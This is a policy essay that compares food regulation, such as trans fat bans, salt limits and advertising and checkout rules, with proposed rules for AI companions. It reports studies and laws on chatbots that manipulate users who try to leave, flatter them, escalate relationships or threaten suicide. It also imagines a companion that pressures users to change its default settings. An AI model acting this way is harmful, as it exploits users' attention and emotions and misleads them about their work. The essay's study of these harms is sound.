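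In 2006, Steen Stender and colleagues reported that the same large McDonald's meal of chicken nuggets and fries contained about 10 grams of trans fat in New York and less than 1 gram in Denmark. Denmark had limited industrial trans fat in 2003 to 2 grams per 100 grams of fat in any food, and the chain could meet that limit by frying in a different oil.

Brandon Restrepo and Matthias Rieger (2016) compared Denmark with a weighted mix of other countries whose death rates had moved in step with Denmark's before the trans fat limit. Over the following three years, Denmark had about 14 fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease per 100,000 people per year than this comparison predicted. The difference is surprisingly large, given that Danish margarine makers had already removed much of the trans fat during the 1990s, so some of it may have another cause.

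In 2005 New York City's health department asked restaurants to stop using trans fat, but a year later about half still used it, the same share as before. The city then banned it, from July 2007 in frying oils and spreads and from July 2008 in everything else restaurants prepared. By November 2008 fewer than 2% of restaurants were using it. Sonia Angell and colleagues (2012) checked thousands of fast-food purchases and found that the average purchase contained 2.4 grams less trans fat after the ban. Saturated fat rose by only about half a gram, so restaurants had not simply swapped one harmful fat for another.

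Several other counties in New York State adopted similar bans, which gave researchers a better comparison than Denmark did. Eric Brandt and colleagues (2017) found that three or more years after a ban, hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes were 6.2% lower than expected from the trend in counties without bans. Restrepo and Rieger estimated a 4.5% fall in deaths from cardiovascular disease.

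The federal government acted later. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe", the status that lets companies use an ingredient without asking for approval. Most foods had to comply by June 2018. By the FDA's estimate, average trans fat intake had already fallen by 78% between 2003 and 2012, as nutrition labels began to list trans fat and cities and states passed their own bans. The federal decision's effect on heart disease is therefore hard to separate from that of the earlier measures.

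In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) began a programme to end the use of industrial trans fat worldwide by 2023. The WHO asks governments either to copy Denmark's limit or to ban partially hydrogenated oils. The programme missed its deadline, but by the end of 2023 the WHO counted 53 countries with such rules, covering 3.7 billion people.

Trans fat suited a ban because laboratories can measure it reliably, so an inspector and a manufacturer who test the same biscuit should get nearly the same result. Other fats could replace it at little extra cost, and customers who wanted crisp fries and flaky pastry did not particularly care which fat was used. Even so, neither Denmark nor New York City set its limit at zero. New York let restaurants serve food with less than half a gram per serving, so they were not fined for traces.

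### Why salt has a limit instead of a ban

Nobody could remove salt from bread in the same way, because people would taste the difference. South Africa therefore set maximum sodium levels for bread, crisps, processed meats, stock cubes and other common foods. The first limits took effect in June 2016 and tighter ones in June 2019. For bread, the limit fell from 400 milligrams of sodium per 100 grams to 380, or from 1 gram of salt to 0.95, so South African bread can still be fairly salty.

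Manufacturers could readily meet South Africa's limits on sodium in processed food. Sanne Peters and colleagues (2017) found that 67% of the products covered by the limits already met them before the first deadline. Early studies that measured sodium in urine before and after the limits took effect suggest that salt intake fell by roughly a gram a day, but they had no comparison country, and people can always add salt at the table.

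People's tastes can adjust if a food changes slowly. In a 2003 Australian experiment, Sam Girgis and colleagues cut the salt in bread by a quarter over six weeks, in small weekly steps, and the volunteers did not notice. Lowering a legal limit in stages applies the same method to every brand at once. Taste still restricts how low the limit can go, and regulators have to find that point by experiment.

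A ban on an assistant's behaviour makes sense if developers can remove the behaviour without losing what people value in the product, and if testers can agree on when the behaviour has occurred. If people value the behaviour itself, a limit is safer.

### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

Manipulating users who try to leave is the chatbot behaviour that most resembles trans fat. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps. In 200 tests per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers identified six kinds of manipulation in the replies. The most common was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies pleaded, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye, or described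 physically holding the user back.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never manipulated the user, so a companion can evidently work without this behaviour. Testers can also recognize it. The two people who classified the replies agreed almost every time, but both had helped write the paper and devise the categories, so a regulator should check that outsiders also agree.

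In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. The share rose with conversation length and passed half in the longest conversations, so the tactic, which depends on a farewell, reaches heavy users most often.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether these messages keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages from the audit, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes.

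| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Pleading ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, apparently because they were telling the chatbot off. Guilt made no measurable difference, perhaps because people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they have known for only 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people replied. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

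A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the "one more thing" message with a neutral goodbye after chats of either 5 or 15 minutes. It worked equally well after both. The message raised people's curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while their expected enjoyment of carrying on stayed at about 57. By that measure, banning such messages would take very little enjoyment away from users.

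One weakness of these experiments is that participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they needed to leave. The extra time was also short, at most 82 seconds more than after a polite goodbye, and the researchers didn't check whether people came back more often the next day. The experiments show that the tactic delays people who are leaving, but not that it makes anyone dependent.

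Competition probably won't stop companion apps from using these replies to keep people from leaving. In a third experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for a reply in which the companion grabbed the user's arm, so companies have some reason to drop the crudest tactics without a rule. But the average was 43 for "one more thing", the message that had kept people longest. Customers barely object to the most effective tactic, which strengthens the case for a rule.

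Some adults might miss clingy chatbot behaviour if it were banned. Three of the audited apps offer a range of fictional characters, and someone who chooses a possessive vampire may want it to object when they go to bed. A rule for adults could keep such behaviour off by default but let users switch it on.

Interviews suggest that AI companions also cling to users outside farewells. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed users into talking longer, claimed to need their care, escalated the relationship and started sexual exchanges that the users didn't want. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide. The study can't show how common any of this is, partly because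 it recruited some participants from among people who had posted about their relationships online.

Banning chatbots from threatening suicide is easier than banning them from asking for care. Almost anyone would recognize a suicide threat, but a partner who never needs anything may not feel like a partner, and some users presumably enjoy being needed. Removing every request for care would change what these users chose.

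### Flattery, warmth and the loss of GPT-4o

Flattery passes the test less clearly than clinging does. People use an assistant to find out whether a plan is sound or an essay is finished, and false praise makes it worse at that job. But experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that people also like the praise. Some users reacted strongly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had reported that the share of sycophantic replies in its tests fell from 14.5% to under 6% with the new model. Some users said they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying customers.

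OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said it had found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests. When it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, people protested again, although the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of the service, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

The protests over losing GPT-4o show that some people valued it, but not why. It was more flattering than its successor, but also warmer and more familiar, and it disappeared with little warning. The protests also don't show which people benefited from the model and which had come to depend on it, since both groups would object to losing it.

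Research gives some reason to doubt that developers can remove a chatbot's flattery and keep its warmth. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher (2025) trained five language models to give warmer replies, and the retrained versions made more factual mistakes and were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. OpenAI's friendlier version of GPT-5 suggests that a careful developer can separate warmth from flattery, but that evidence comes from the company's own tests.

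Warmth itself looks more like salt. A little makes an assistant pleasant, but its appeal faded over the month in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so people's taste for warmth may adapt as their taste for salt in bread does. A developer could reduce warmth in stages instead of overnight. But secretly changing a companion's personality seems worse than secretly changing a bread recipe, so the developer should tell users about the change, even though they will then be looking for it.

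### What New York's law bans

New York has gone furthest in banning behaviours. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars companies from offering minors an AI companion with any of twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. These are features that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
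- imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority
- present outputs as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user or engage in sycophancy
- raise the user's emotions unprompted
- use personal or health information that the user gave in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before
- deceive minors about the chatbot being a machine
- simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation
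- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and adults
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
- produce or describe sexually explicit material

Some of these bans pass the test easily, because a homework assistant loses nothing if it can't encourage self-harm or pose as a human. Others would remove something useful. A ban on personal opinions could stop the assistant from telling a child which of two opening sentences reads better. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) relays another example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection and AI. A child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The ban on using older health information might stop the chatbot from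 warning the child.

The law applies not just to companion apps but to any generative AI with a language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which would seem to include ChatGPT. It exempts customer service bots and research or technical tools only if they can't respond on other subjects. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft covered tutoring and language-learning tools that pose none of the dangers of a companion. The law also affects adults, because a company may offer the banned features only to users whose age it has checked.

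To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show that a design feature produced one of these outputs "at any point" in an interaction, but not that the company intended the output or that a child was harmed. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order a company to give up its profits or destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data.

"At any point" is a strict standard because assistants vary their replies. If an assistant sent a million replies a day to children in New York and flattered them in one of every 10,000, it would send 100 flattering replies a day. If a court counted each as a violation, the company could owe up to $2.5 million a day. A company might argue that one stray reply is not a "design feature", and Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers the point uncertain. The trans fat rules avoided this problem by allowing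 a small amount. A ban on flattery needs a similar allowance, since no developer can guarantee that a language model will never overpraise a child.

### How the other rules define a breach

Narrower bans in Connecticut and Washington also take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's ban has applied since February 2025. China's national internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI in December 2025. The rules differ most in whom they protect and what an enforcer would have to show.

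| Rule | Whom it protects | What an enforcer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are under 18 | The company lacked preventive measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" |
| Washington | Users the company knows are under 18, and users of chatbots directed to minors | The company failed to take "reasonable measures" |
| China (draft) | All users | The service obstructed a user who asked to leave, or its designers aimed at dependence |
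| European Union | Everyone | A manipulative technique distorted someone's decision and was likely to cause significant harm |

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) and Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) list nearly the same eight manipulative techniques. The techniques include excessive praise, romantic bonding, encouraging secrecy from parents, asking for gifts to keep the relationship going, and simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave.

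That last item covers the companion that pleaded with users in the farewell experiments, but it may miss the message that worked best, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," because it expresses no distress. Another item covers statements designed to discourage breaks, but an enforcer would have to prove that the message was designed for that purpose. A simpler rule would allow only a brief goodbye once a user has said they are leaving, except in emergencies.

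Purpose matters even more in Connecticut, whose ban covers only techniques "intended to extend interaction". A model may have learned from romantic fiction or users' ratings to discourage people from leaving, without any engineer intending it. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps profit from longer use, but they have no internal documents showing that the companies deliberately designed the farewell messages. The law's reference to "industry standards" is also a weakness. If a court took this to mean common practice, a company could defend itself by pointing to rivals whose chatbots discourage leaving just as much. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis of the law by the Future of Privacy Forum, adds that nobody has defined "inappropriate emotional dependence", which the law also tells companies to prevent.

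Only the attorney general can enforce these provisions in Connecticut, but Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that individuals can sue in Washington. Washington's "reasonable measures" standard seems the most workable of the three states' approaches. It gives a company a defence for a single failure if the company tested its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and kept records, but no defence if it never tested. A judge would still have to decide how many failures are too many.

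The easiest rule to test is in the Chinese draft. A companion service must provide a convenient way out and stop promptly when the user asks to leave, whether by button or keyword, and an inspector could check this in an afternoon. The draft also forbids providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, but a violation would be much harder to prove without seeing a company's internal plans.

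The European ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but it is the hardest to use against a chatbot that simply tries to stop users leaving. An enforcer has to show that the system used subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these materially impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that the person then made a choice they would not otherwise have made. The choice must also have caused significant harm, or been reasonably likely to. A randomized experiment could show what users would otherwise have chosen, by comparing them with people who received a polite goodbye. But no court is likely to call 82 seconds of extra chat a significant harm. The ban is better suited to a companion that talks someone out of seeking medical help than to one that keeps them up late.

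### Where encouragement ends and flattery begins

Suppose a 15-year-old shows an assistant a history essay and asks whether it is ready to hand in. The opening is clear, but one date is wrong and the main claim has no evidence. One assistant praises the opening, points out both problems and adds that they won't take long to fix. Another calls the essay brilliant and tells the student to hand it in. The second assistant is flattering the student, while the first is encouraging them, because its praise is true and helps them improve the essay.

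A single reply isn't always enough to identify flattery, since "brilliant" might be fair for a better essay. A tester could write a strong version and a weak version of the essay and show each one to each assistant 100 times. Suppose the first assistant calls the strong version ready 95 times and the weak one 10 times, while the second calls the strong version ready 98 times and the weak one 90 times. If half of the student's essays are ready, an essay that the first assistant calls ready will be ready about 90% of the time (95 out of 105). For the second assistant, the figure is 52% (98 out of 188), barely above the 50% of essays that are ready anyway. The test detects flattery by checking whether the praise depends on the work, so nobody has to judge the tone.

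Personal conversations are harder to test because there may be no right answer to check the praise against. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" under New York's law. Brinsa reports that the forum's example is a chatbot telling a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me ...".

When a child describes being bullied and a chatbot replies "I'm proud of you", the effect of the praise depends on what the chatbot says next. Suggesting that the child tell a parent or teacher uses the praise to get the child help, while adding that the child can always come back and tell it anything encourages the child to rely on the chatbot. Washington's law could treat these two replies differently, because it bans praise only when it is excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use. New York's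 might ban both, since "I'm proud" implies a human emotion. A developer could satisfy either law by having the chatbot tell the child that speaking up took courage, and then ask which adult they would feel safe talking to.

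## Advertising, placement, defaults and children's access

Governments can also change how people encounter a product without changing the product itself. Shoppers are more likely to pick up a chocolate bar beside the till, where they wait to pay, than the same bar at the back of the shop. Similar choices for AI assistants include whether a companion may send the first message of the day and whether it remembers yesterday's conversation unless the user objects.

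### Fewer advertisements in Chile and London

From June 2016, Chile banned advertisements for "high-in" products during children's programmes and any others where children made up at least a fifth of the audience. It also banned cartoon characters, toys and similar appeals to children from all advertising for these products. In mid-2018 it also banned all television advertisements for them between 6 am and 10 pm.

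Dillman Carpentier, Mediano Stoltze and colleagues (2023), in *Restricting child-directed ads is effective, but adding a time-based ban is better*, sampled two weeks of programming a year on eight channels. The channels showed 42% fewer advertisements for high-in products a year after the children's rules began than before the law, and 64% fewer after the daytime ban. The average number of these advertisements that children aged 4 to 12 saw each day fell from about three to 0.8 by 2019.

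The children's rules left a large gap because children's programmes had accounted for only 30% of children's exposure to the advertising. The number of advertisements for high-in products shown after 10 pm fell by 56%, although they were still allowed then, so companies didn't move them to the late evening.

The study has no comparison country and covers only television, so it would miss any advertising that moved to the internet. It also leaves out advertisements that show a brand but no product. *Beverage industry TV advertising shifts after a stepwise mandatory food marketing restriction* found that the share of Chilean drinks advertisements of this kind rose by 7 percentage points, while drinks under the nutrient limits took over the airtime that sugary ones had lost. Nobody can separate the daytime ban's effect on what people ate from that of stricter nutrient limits, which took effect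 at about the same time. Households' total calories did not clearly fall further in that phase, which suggests that the extra effect was small.

In February 2019, Transport for London removed advertisements for unhealthy food from its trains, buses and stations, which account for about 40% of spending on outdoor advertising in the city. *Changes in household food and drink purchases following restrictions on the advertisement* (Yau, Berger and colleagues, 2022) compared the groceries of 977 London households with those of 993 in the north of England. Over the next ten months, London households bought 6.7% fewer calories from unhealthy products than expected from the comparison, or about 55 fewer per person per day. The paper describes this as slower growth rather than an absolute fall.

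Calories from chocolate and sweets were 19.4% lower than predicted, but calories from sugary drinks didn't clearly change. Chocolate makers had no healthier products to advertise, so they had to stop advertising on the transport network, while a cola maker could still show passengers its brand by advertising its diet version.

The size of the overall effect is hard to believe. At 81 grams less sugar per household per week, it is ten times the reduction attributed to Britain's soft drinks levy in the main household study. Some other difference between London and the north may explain part of it, although a test using a false start date five months earlier showed no effect.

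Bristol's experience adds to the doubt. The city council banned similar advertisements from its bus stops and other sites, and Buckland, Sillero-Rejon and colleagues (2026) evaluated the ban with almost the same method in *Evaluating the changes in household purchases of foods and drinks*. Households bought 6.1% more calories from unhealthy products than predicted, with a margin of error from 0.7% fewer to 12.9% more. The sample included only 217 Bristol households. The council also owns only about 30% of the city's outdoor advertising space, so people may have kept seeing nearly as many advertisements as before. Even so, a fall like London's looks unlikely in Bristol.

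### Britain bans the product but not the brand

Since 5 January 2026, companies in the UK may not advertise "less healthy" products on television between 5:30 am and 9 pm, or pay to advertise them online at any hour. The ban covers 13 categories, including crisps, sweet biscuits and ready meals. Companies can still advertise a brand, or a range that includes less healthy products, if the advertisement doesn't show a specific one. The UK government's *Response to brand advertising exemption from advertising restrictions for less healthy food* (2025) explains that ministers didn't want to "pigeon-hole" brands as unhealthy, because they hoped companies would improve their recipes and advertise the healthier versions.

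Ministers expect the ban to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, or about one and a half calories a day for each of roughly 13 million children. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, estimates that the rules affect 8% of spending on food advertising, which could fall to 1% as companies move to exempt kinds of advertising. Extending the rules to brands, outdoor sites and more categories would raise the share to as much as 33%. Some of this shift to exempt advertising may have started early. The Food Foundation's *Regulation failing as report shows food industry finds new ways to advertise* reports that food companies spent 28% more on outdoor advertising in 2024 than in 2021, after the government had announced its plans.

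The rules have changed what advertisements show. Business Quarter's *Advertising restrictions reshape British Christmas campaigns* (2026) reports that an advertising technology firm examined 210 Christmas advertisements over three years. The share showing an identifiable unhealthy product fell from 23% in 2024 to 2% in 2026, while the share featuring celebrities rose from 30% to 56%. Advanced Television's *HFSS restrictions hit short-term sales potential* (2026) reports that another firm, which tests advertisements on viewers, rated those from affected categories 8.3% lower for short-term sales potential and about the same for building the brand. (HFSS stands for "high in fat, salt and sugar".) This is roughly what one would expect from a rule that stops advertisements from showing unhealthy products but still allows them to promote the brand. The regulator has begun to enforce the ban, and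 *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules* (West, 2026) reports its first six rulings.

None of this shows whether children eat differently. Researchers studying that question will have trouble choosing a starting date because advertisers agreed to follow the rules voluntarily from October 2025.

### Clearing the checkout

Since October 2022, larger stores in England have had to keep unhealthy food at least two metres from checkouts and queues, off the ends of aisles and away from the entrance. The rule covers stores of at least 2,000 square feet (186 square metres) whose owners have 50 or more staff, according to *Protocol for a quasi-experimental analysis*, and exempts specialist stores such as chocolate shops.

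Most shops in a small study complied with the rule, at least roughly. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) filmed displays in 23 stores before and after it took effect. Ingredients Network's *HFSS product placement regulation hits unhealthy food displays* (2025) reports that unhealthy products' share of the restricted space fell from 38% to 6%. But one store still gave them 74% of its entrance display. NatCen had trouble recruiting shops, and its *HFSS Display in Supermarkets* (2025) warns that the four chains in the study don't represent the whole trade.

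Sales changed much less than displays did. University of Leeds' *Positive impact of supermarket junk food restrictions revealed* describes an analysis of sales records from three large supermarket chains. After the rule began, the unhealthy products it covered fell from 20 to 19 of every 100 items sold, which the researchers estimate meant two million fewer sold a day. The drop was sudden, so a gradual rise in the cost of living probably doesn't explain it. The drop was similar in poorer and richer areas.

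Two of the three chains showed a clear drop and the third showed none. Some chains also rearranged their shops in Scotland and Wales, which weakens those countries as a comparison. Three of four chains said the rule had affected their recipe plans, and an item with a healthier recipe can leave the count even if shoppers keep buying the same things.

The law barred shops from putting certain products in the best positions but didn't specify what should replace them. Some shops filled the ends of aisles with healthier food or household goods, and others with alcohol, exempt products or advertising screens. Some also lengthened aisles and added free-standing displays where the rule didn't apply. Enforcement seems to have been light. HASP, a British data service, notes that those surveyed reported no warnings or fines. Still, the rule reduced sales slightly, and 56% of shoppers noticed no change.

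### School dinners and new supermarkets

American school meals changed more than either advertising or shop displays did. The Healthy, Hunger-Free Kids Act of 2010 required schools in the national lunch programme to serve more whole grains and vegetables, keep calories within a range and make sure each child took a fruit or vegetable. The standards began in 2012. Government researchers score meals from 0 to 100 for how well they follow dietary guidelines, and the average score for school lunches rose from 57.9 in 2009–10 to 81.5 five years later.

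In surveys of about 173,000 young people aged 10 to 17, Erica Kenney and colleagues (2020) found no significant change in the overall obesity trend after the law. Among children in poverty, who are more likely to eat school meals, they estimated that obesity in 2018 was 47% lower than it would have been without the law. That estimate assumes that a rising trend would have continued for several years, and it relies on heights and weights reported by parents. The survey also switched from telephone to post and internet in 2016. The evidence that the law reduced obesity is much weaker than the evidence that it improved school meals.

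Poorer Americans eat less healthily than richer ones, and many live in "food deserts", neighbourhoods without a large grocery shop, so governments subsidized new supermarkets there. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality* (2019), Hunt Allcott, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues followed the grocery purchases of tens of thousands of households as supermarkets opened nearby. People shopped at the new store but bought food that was hardly any healthier. Most had already been driving to a supermarket elsewhere, so the new one mainly saved them travel.

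The researchers then used an economic model to estimate how much the gap in healthy eating would shrink if poorer households had the same products available, at the same prices, as richer ones. It would shrink by only about 10%. The other 90% came from differences in what people chose when they had the same options. Those differences may come from schooling, upbringing or years of advertising, so the result doesn't mean that surroundings are unimportant. The 10% is also an average, and someone without a car may gain far more from a shop within walking distance.

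A new supermarket adds vegetables to a family's existing choices, while the school lunch standards changed the meal that children get without choosing. Schools also removed many of the competing foods, so their results can't show the effect of changing the default alone. Disney's theme parks come closer to isolating that effect. They made healthier side dishes and drinks standard in children's meals, and parents could still ask for chips or a soft drink. John Peters and colleagues (2016) found that families kept the healthier side 48% of the time and the healthier drink 66% of the time. Many parents evidently accepted the default, though parents on holiday may be unusually indulgent or tired.

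### Messages that call users back

When an AI companion sends the message "I've been thinking about you", it is advertising itself to a user who can be expected to reply. The message costs the company almost nothing and can arrive when the user is alone or in bed. A rule could require unprompted messages to be off by default, or ban them at night.

Chile's experience suggests that a night-time limit on messages should cover everyone. A limit that protected only identified children would miss those using an adult's account, just as the children's television rules missed children watching the news or a soap opera with their parents. The limit would also need to cover bland messages. If it banned only affectionate ones, a company could send "Luna has a new outfit" instead, much as soft drink makers kept advertising the brand. An exception for messages that users have scheduled would still allow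 medication reminders and language lessons.

Sending no notifications may not be the best default, though. In a two-week experiment, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 smartphone users in India to different notification schedules. People who received notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. People who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious about what they were missing. These results are self-reported moods over only two weeks, and the notifications included messages from real friends. Even so, one daily summary would be a sensible alternative to test against a complete ban.

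Companies could also move their appeals to email or to advertisements on social media. A regulator should therefore count every channel through which an app contacts its users. Otherwise, it may only shift the appeals from one channel to another, as Britain may have done by leaving posters out of its advertising ban.

### The end of the conversation

Someone who has just typed "goodnight" to a chatbot is in a similar position to a shopper at the till. Both have finished what they came for, but a small temptation can lead the shopper to buy more or the user to keep chatting. De Freitas and colleagues found this effect among chatbot users in their farewell experiment.

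English shops filled the cleared space with products the law didn't cover, including alcohol. Similarly, a developer told to remove guilt-laden pleas could replace them with a cliffhanger, a quiz or an offer to generate a picture. This is another reason for the rule to allow only a brief goodbye instead of listing forbidden replies.

*AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission (JCOTS), lists "conversation prolongation" and "weak disengagement mechanisms" among the design features that carry emotional risks. It also says there is little evidence so far that such features cause harm across the population. Britain's supermarket rule suggests that similar rules for chatbots would have modest effects, since clearing most of the prime display space changed about one item in a hundred.

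### Memory, persona and a less agreeable mode

Many people never open a settings menu, so the developer decides for them whether an assistant has a warm persona and whether it remembers what they say. Researchers at the University of Chicago tested a comparable default by asking some of 76 Netflix users to turn off autoplay, which starts the next episode without being asked. Those people watched less per day and in shorter sessions, though they could still choose to start the next episode with one press of a button. The sample was small, and chatting differs from watching.

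The case for changing the default is stronger for persona than for memory. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models produced more attachment than cold ones and were no more helpful, so most users would lose little with a moderately neutral persona. Memory is more useful because it saves people from explaining their job or their allergies every time, and OpenAI found only individual cases in which it made sycophancy worse. A developer could keep practical facts by default and ask before storing emotional confessions, although software won't always be able to tell which of the two a statement like "I can't eat before exams" is.

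An optional "candid mode" resembles the new supermarket. It would help people who already wanted franker answers and had trouble getting them. But the people who most need disagreement may be the least likely to switch it on, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the model that flattered them. Legislators should be wary of a company that offers such a mode as its answer to sycophancy, unless the company also publishes how many people use it.

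Suppose a service has a million users. If candid mode is optional and 5% switch it on, it reaches 50,000 people. If it is the default and 40% switch it off, it reaches 600,000. Both percentages are invented, though the second is close to the opt-out rate among Disney's families. A default is easier to defend than a ban because users who strongly prefer praise can still have it.

A company that dislikes a default can try to persuade customers to change it. In 2010, American regulators stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on debit card purchases and cash withdrawals unless customers had opted in. Banks then urged customers to opt in through letters, calls and sales pitches. An AI companion could be more persuasive than a letter, for example by telling a user that it feels distant and would be itself again if they changed one setting. A rule about defaults therefore also needs to stop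 the assistant from asking people to change them.

### Reminders and gaming limits

Reminders are the mildest way to limit how long people spend with a product, and the available results are poor. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they had to enter a passcode to continue. They set the passcode themselves, so it delayed them by only a few seconds. In TikTok's tests, the tool reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to internal documents that became public through a lawsuit by Kentucky and that NPR reported in 2024.

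Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied a message that appeared on a gambling site after 1,000 slot machine games in a row. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop. Adding advice and a note that few people play for so long about doubled that share to 1.39%, but more than 98% of players still continued.

These results give reason to doubt that the break reminders in state chatbot laws will work well. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require a reminder every three hours for all users. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require the same reminder only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington require one every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, people who could set their own limits in advance cut their use by 16%. Those people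 had volunteered for a study, but a limit that someone has planned still seems more promising than an interruption they didn't ask for.

China went much further with online games. In November 2019 it limited under-18s to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 pm and 8 am. In September 2021 it cut this to one hour, from 8 pm to 9 pm, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Players must register with their real identity.

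David Zendle and colleagues (2023) used records of more than seven billion hours of play to test whether the earlier limits reduced heavy gaming. They found no credible evidence of a reduction, and accounts were slightly more likely to show heavy play in a given week after the limits took effect. But the records didn't include players' ages, and the limits didn't apply to adults, so a reduction among children could have been hidden in the total.

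The 2021 limits look more effective in the companies' own figures. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors' share of time spent on its games in China fell from 6.4% in September 2020 to 0.7% a year later. But the company can count only the minors it recognizes, and a child who uses a grandparent's identity is counted as an adult. Strict limits probably did reduce children's play, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of it moved to other accounts. Neither set of figures shows whether children slept more, did better at school or became happier.

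Character.AI avoided having to choose a time limit by ending open-ended chat for under-18s. Like China's approach, this depends on knowing who is under 18.

### How an assistant finds out a user's age

A school doesn't have to check whether the people in its lunch queue are children, but an assistant sees only text and perhaps a birth date that the user typed in. The JCOTS report distinguishes three ways for a company to determine users' ages. It can ask them, estimate their age from their behaviour or appearance, or verify it with a document such as a driving licence. Asking is easy, but users may lie. Verification is more reliable, but adults may not want to show a passport before discussing something private, such as a divorce.

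Age estimation lies in between, and it will always misjudge some people's ages. In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, tested six systems that estimate age from faces. The best had an average error of about three years on one large set of photographs. Such a system can tell most 10-year-olds from most 30-year-olds, but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that predicts age from how people use ChatGPT. If the prediction is uncertain, the system applies the settings for minors, which an adult can remove by proving their age.

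The more minors a rule requires a service to identify, the more adults will have to prove their age. Suppose a service has ten million users, a million of them under 18, and its system identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. (These error rates are invented.) It will restrict 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, and miss 100,000 minors. If the company adjusts the system to catch 99% of minors and this means flagging 20% of adults, it will miss only 10,000 minors but restrict 1.8 million adults.

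State laws deal with this in different ways:

| When the protections apply | Where | Effect on adults |
|---|---|---|
| After the company has tried to estimate age | Colorado; Georgia, in some cases | Some have to prove their age |
| When the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Most states with protections for minors | Few checks |
| To everyone equally | Rhode Island and New York's original companion law | No checks, but no special protection for children either |

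Tobey and colleagues explain that Colorado and Georgia require "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating users' ages. Georgia requires them only where they are proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that can produce sexually explicit material. New York will also move towards age checks when its newer law on features for minors takes effect.

The "reason to know" standard spares most adults, but it can reward a company for not looking. A developer that analyses conversations for signs of age will discover children and take on duties towards them, while a rival that doesn't look may claim ignorance. Much depends on what courts accept as a reason to know. If a user mentions their maths teacher, a spelling test and their eleventh birthday, the company shouldn't be able to claim it didn't know the user was a child. But a parent or a teacher might mention the first two,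 so a single clue can't be enough.

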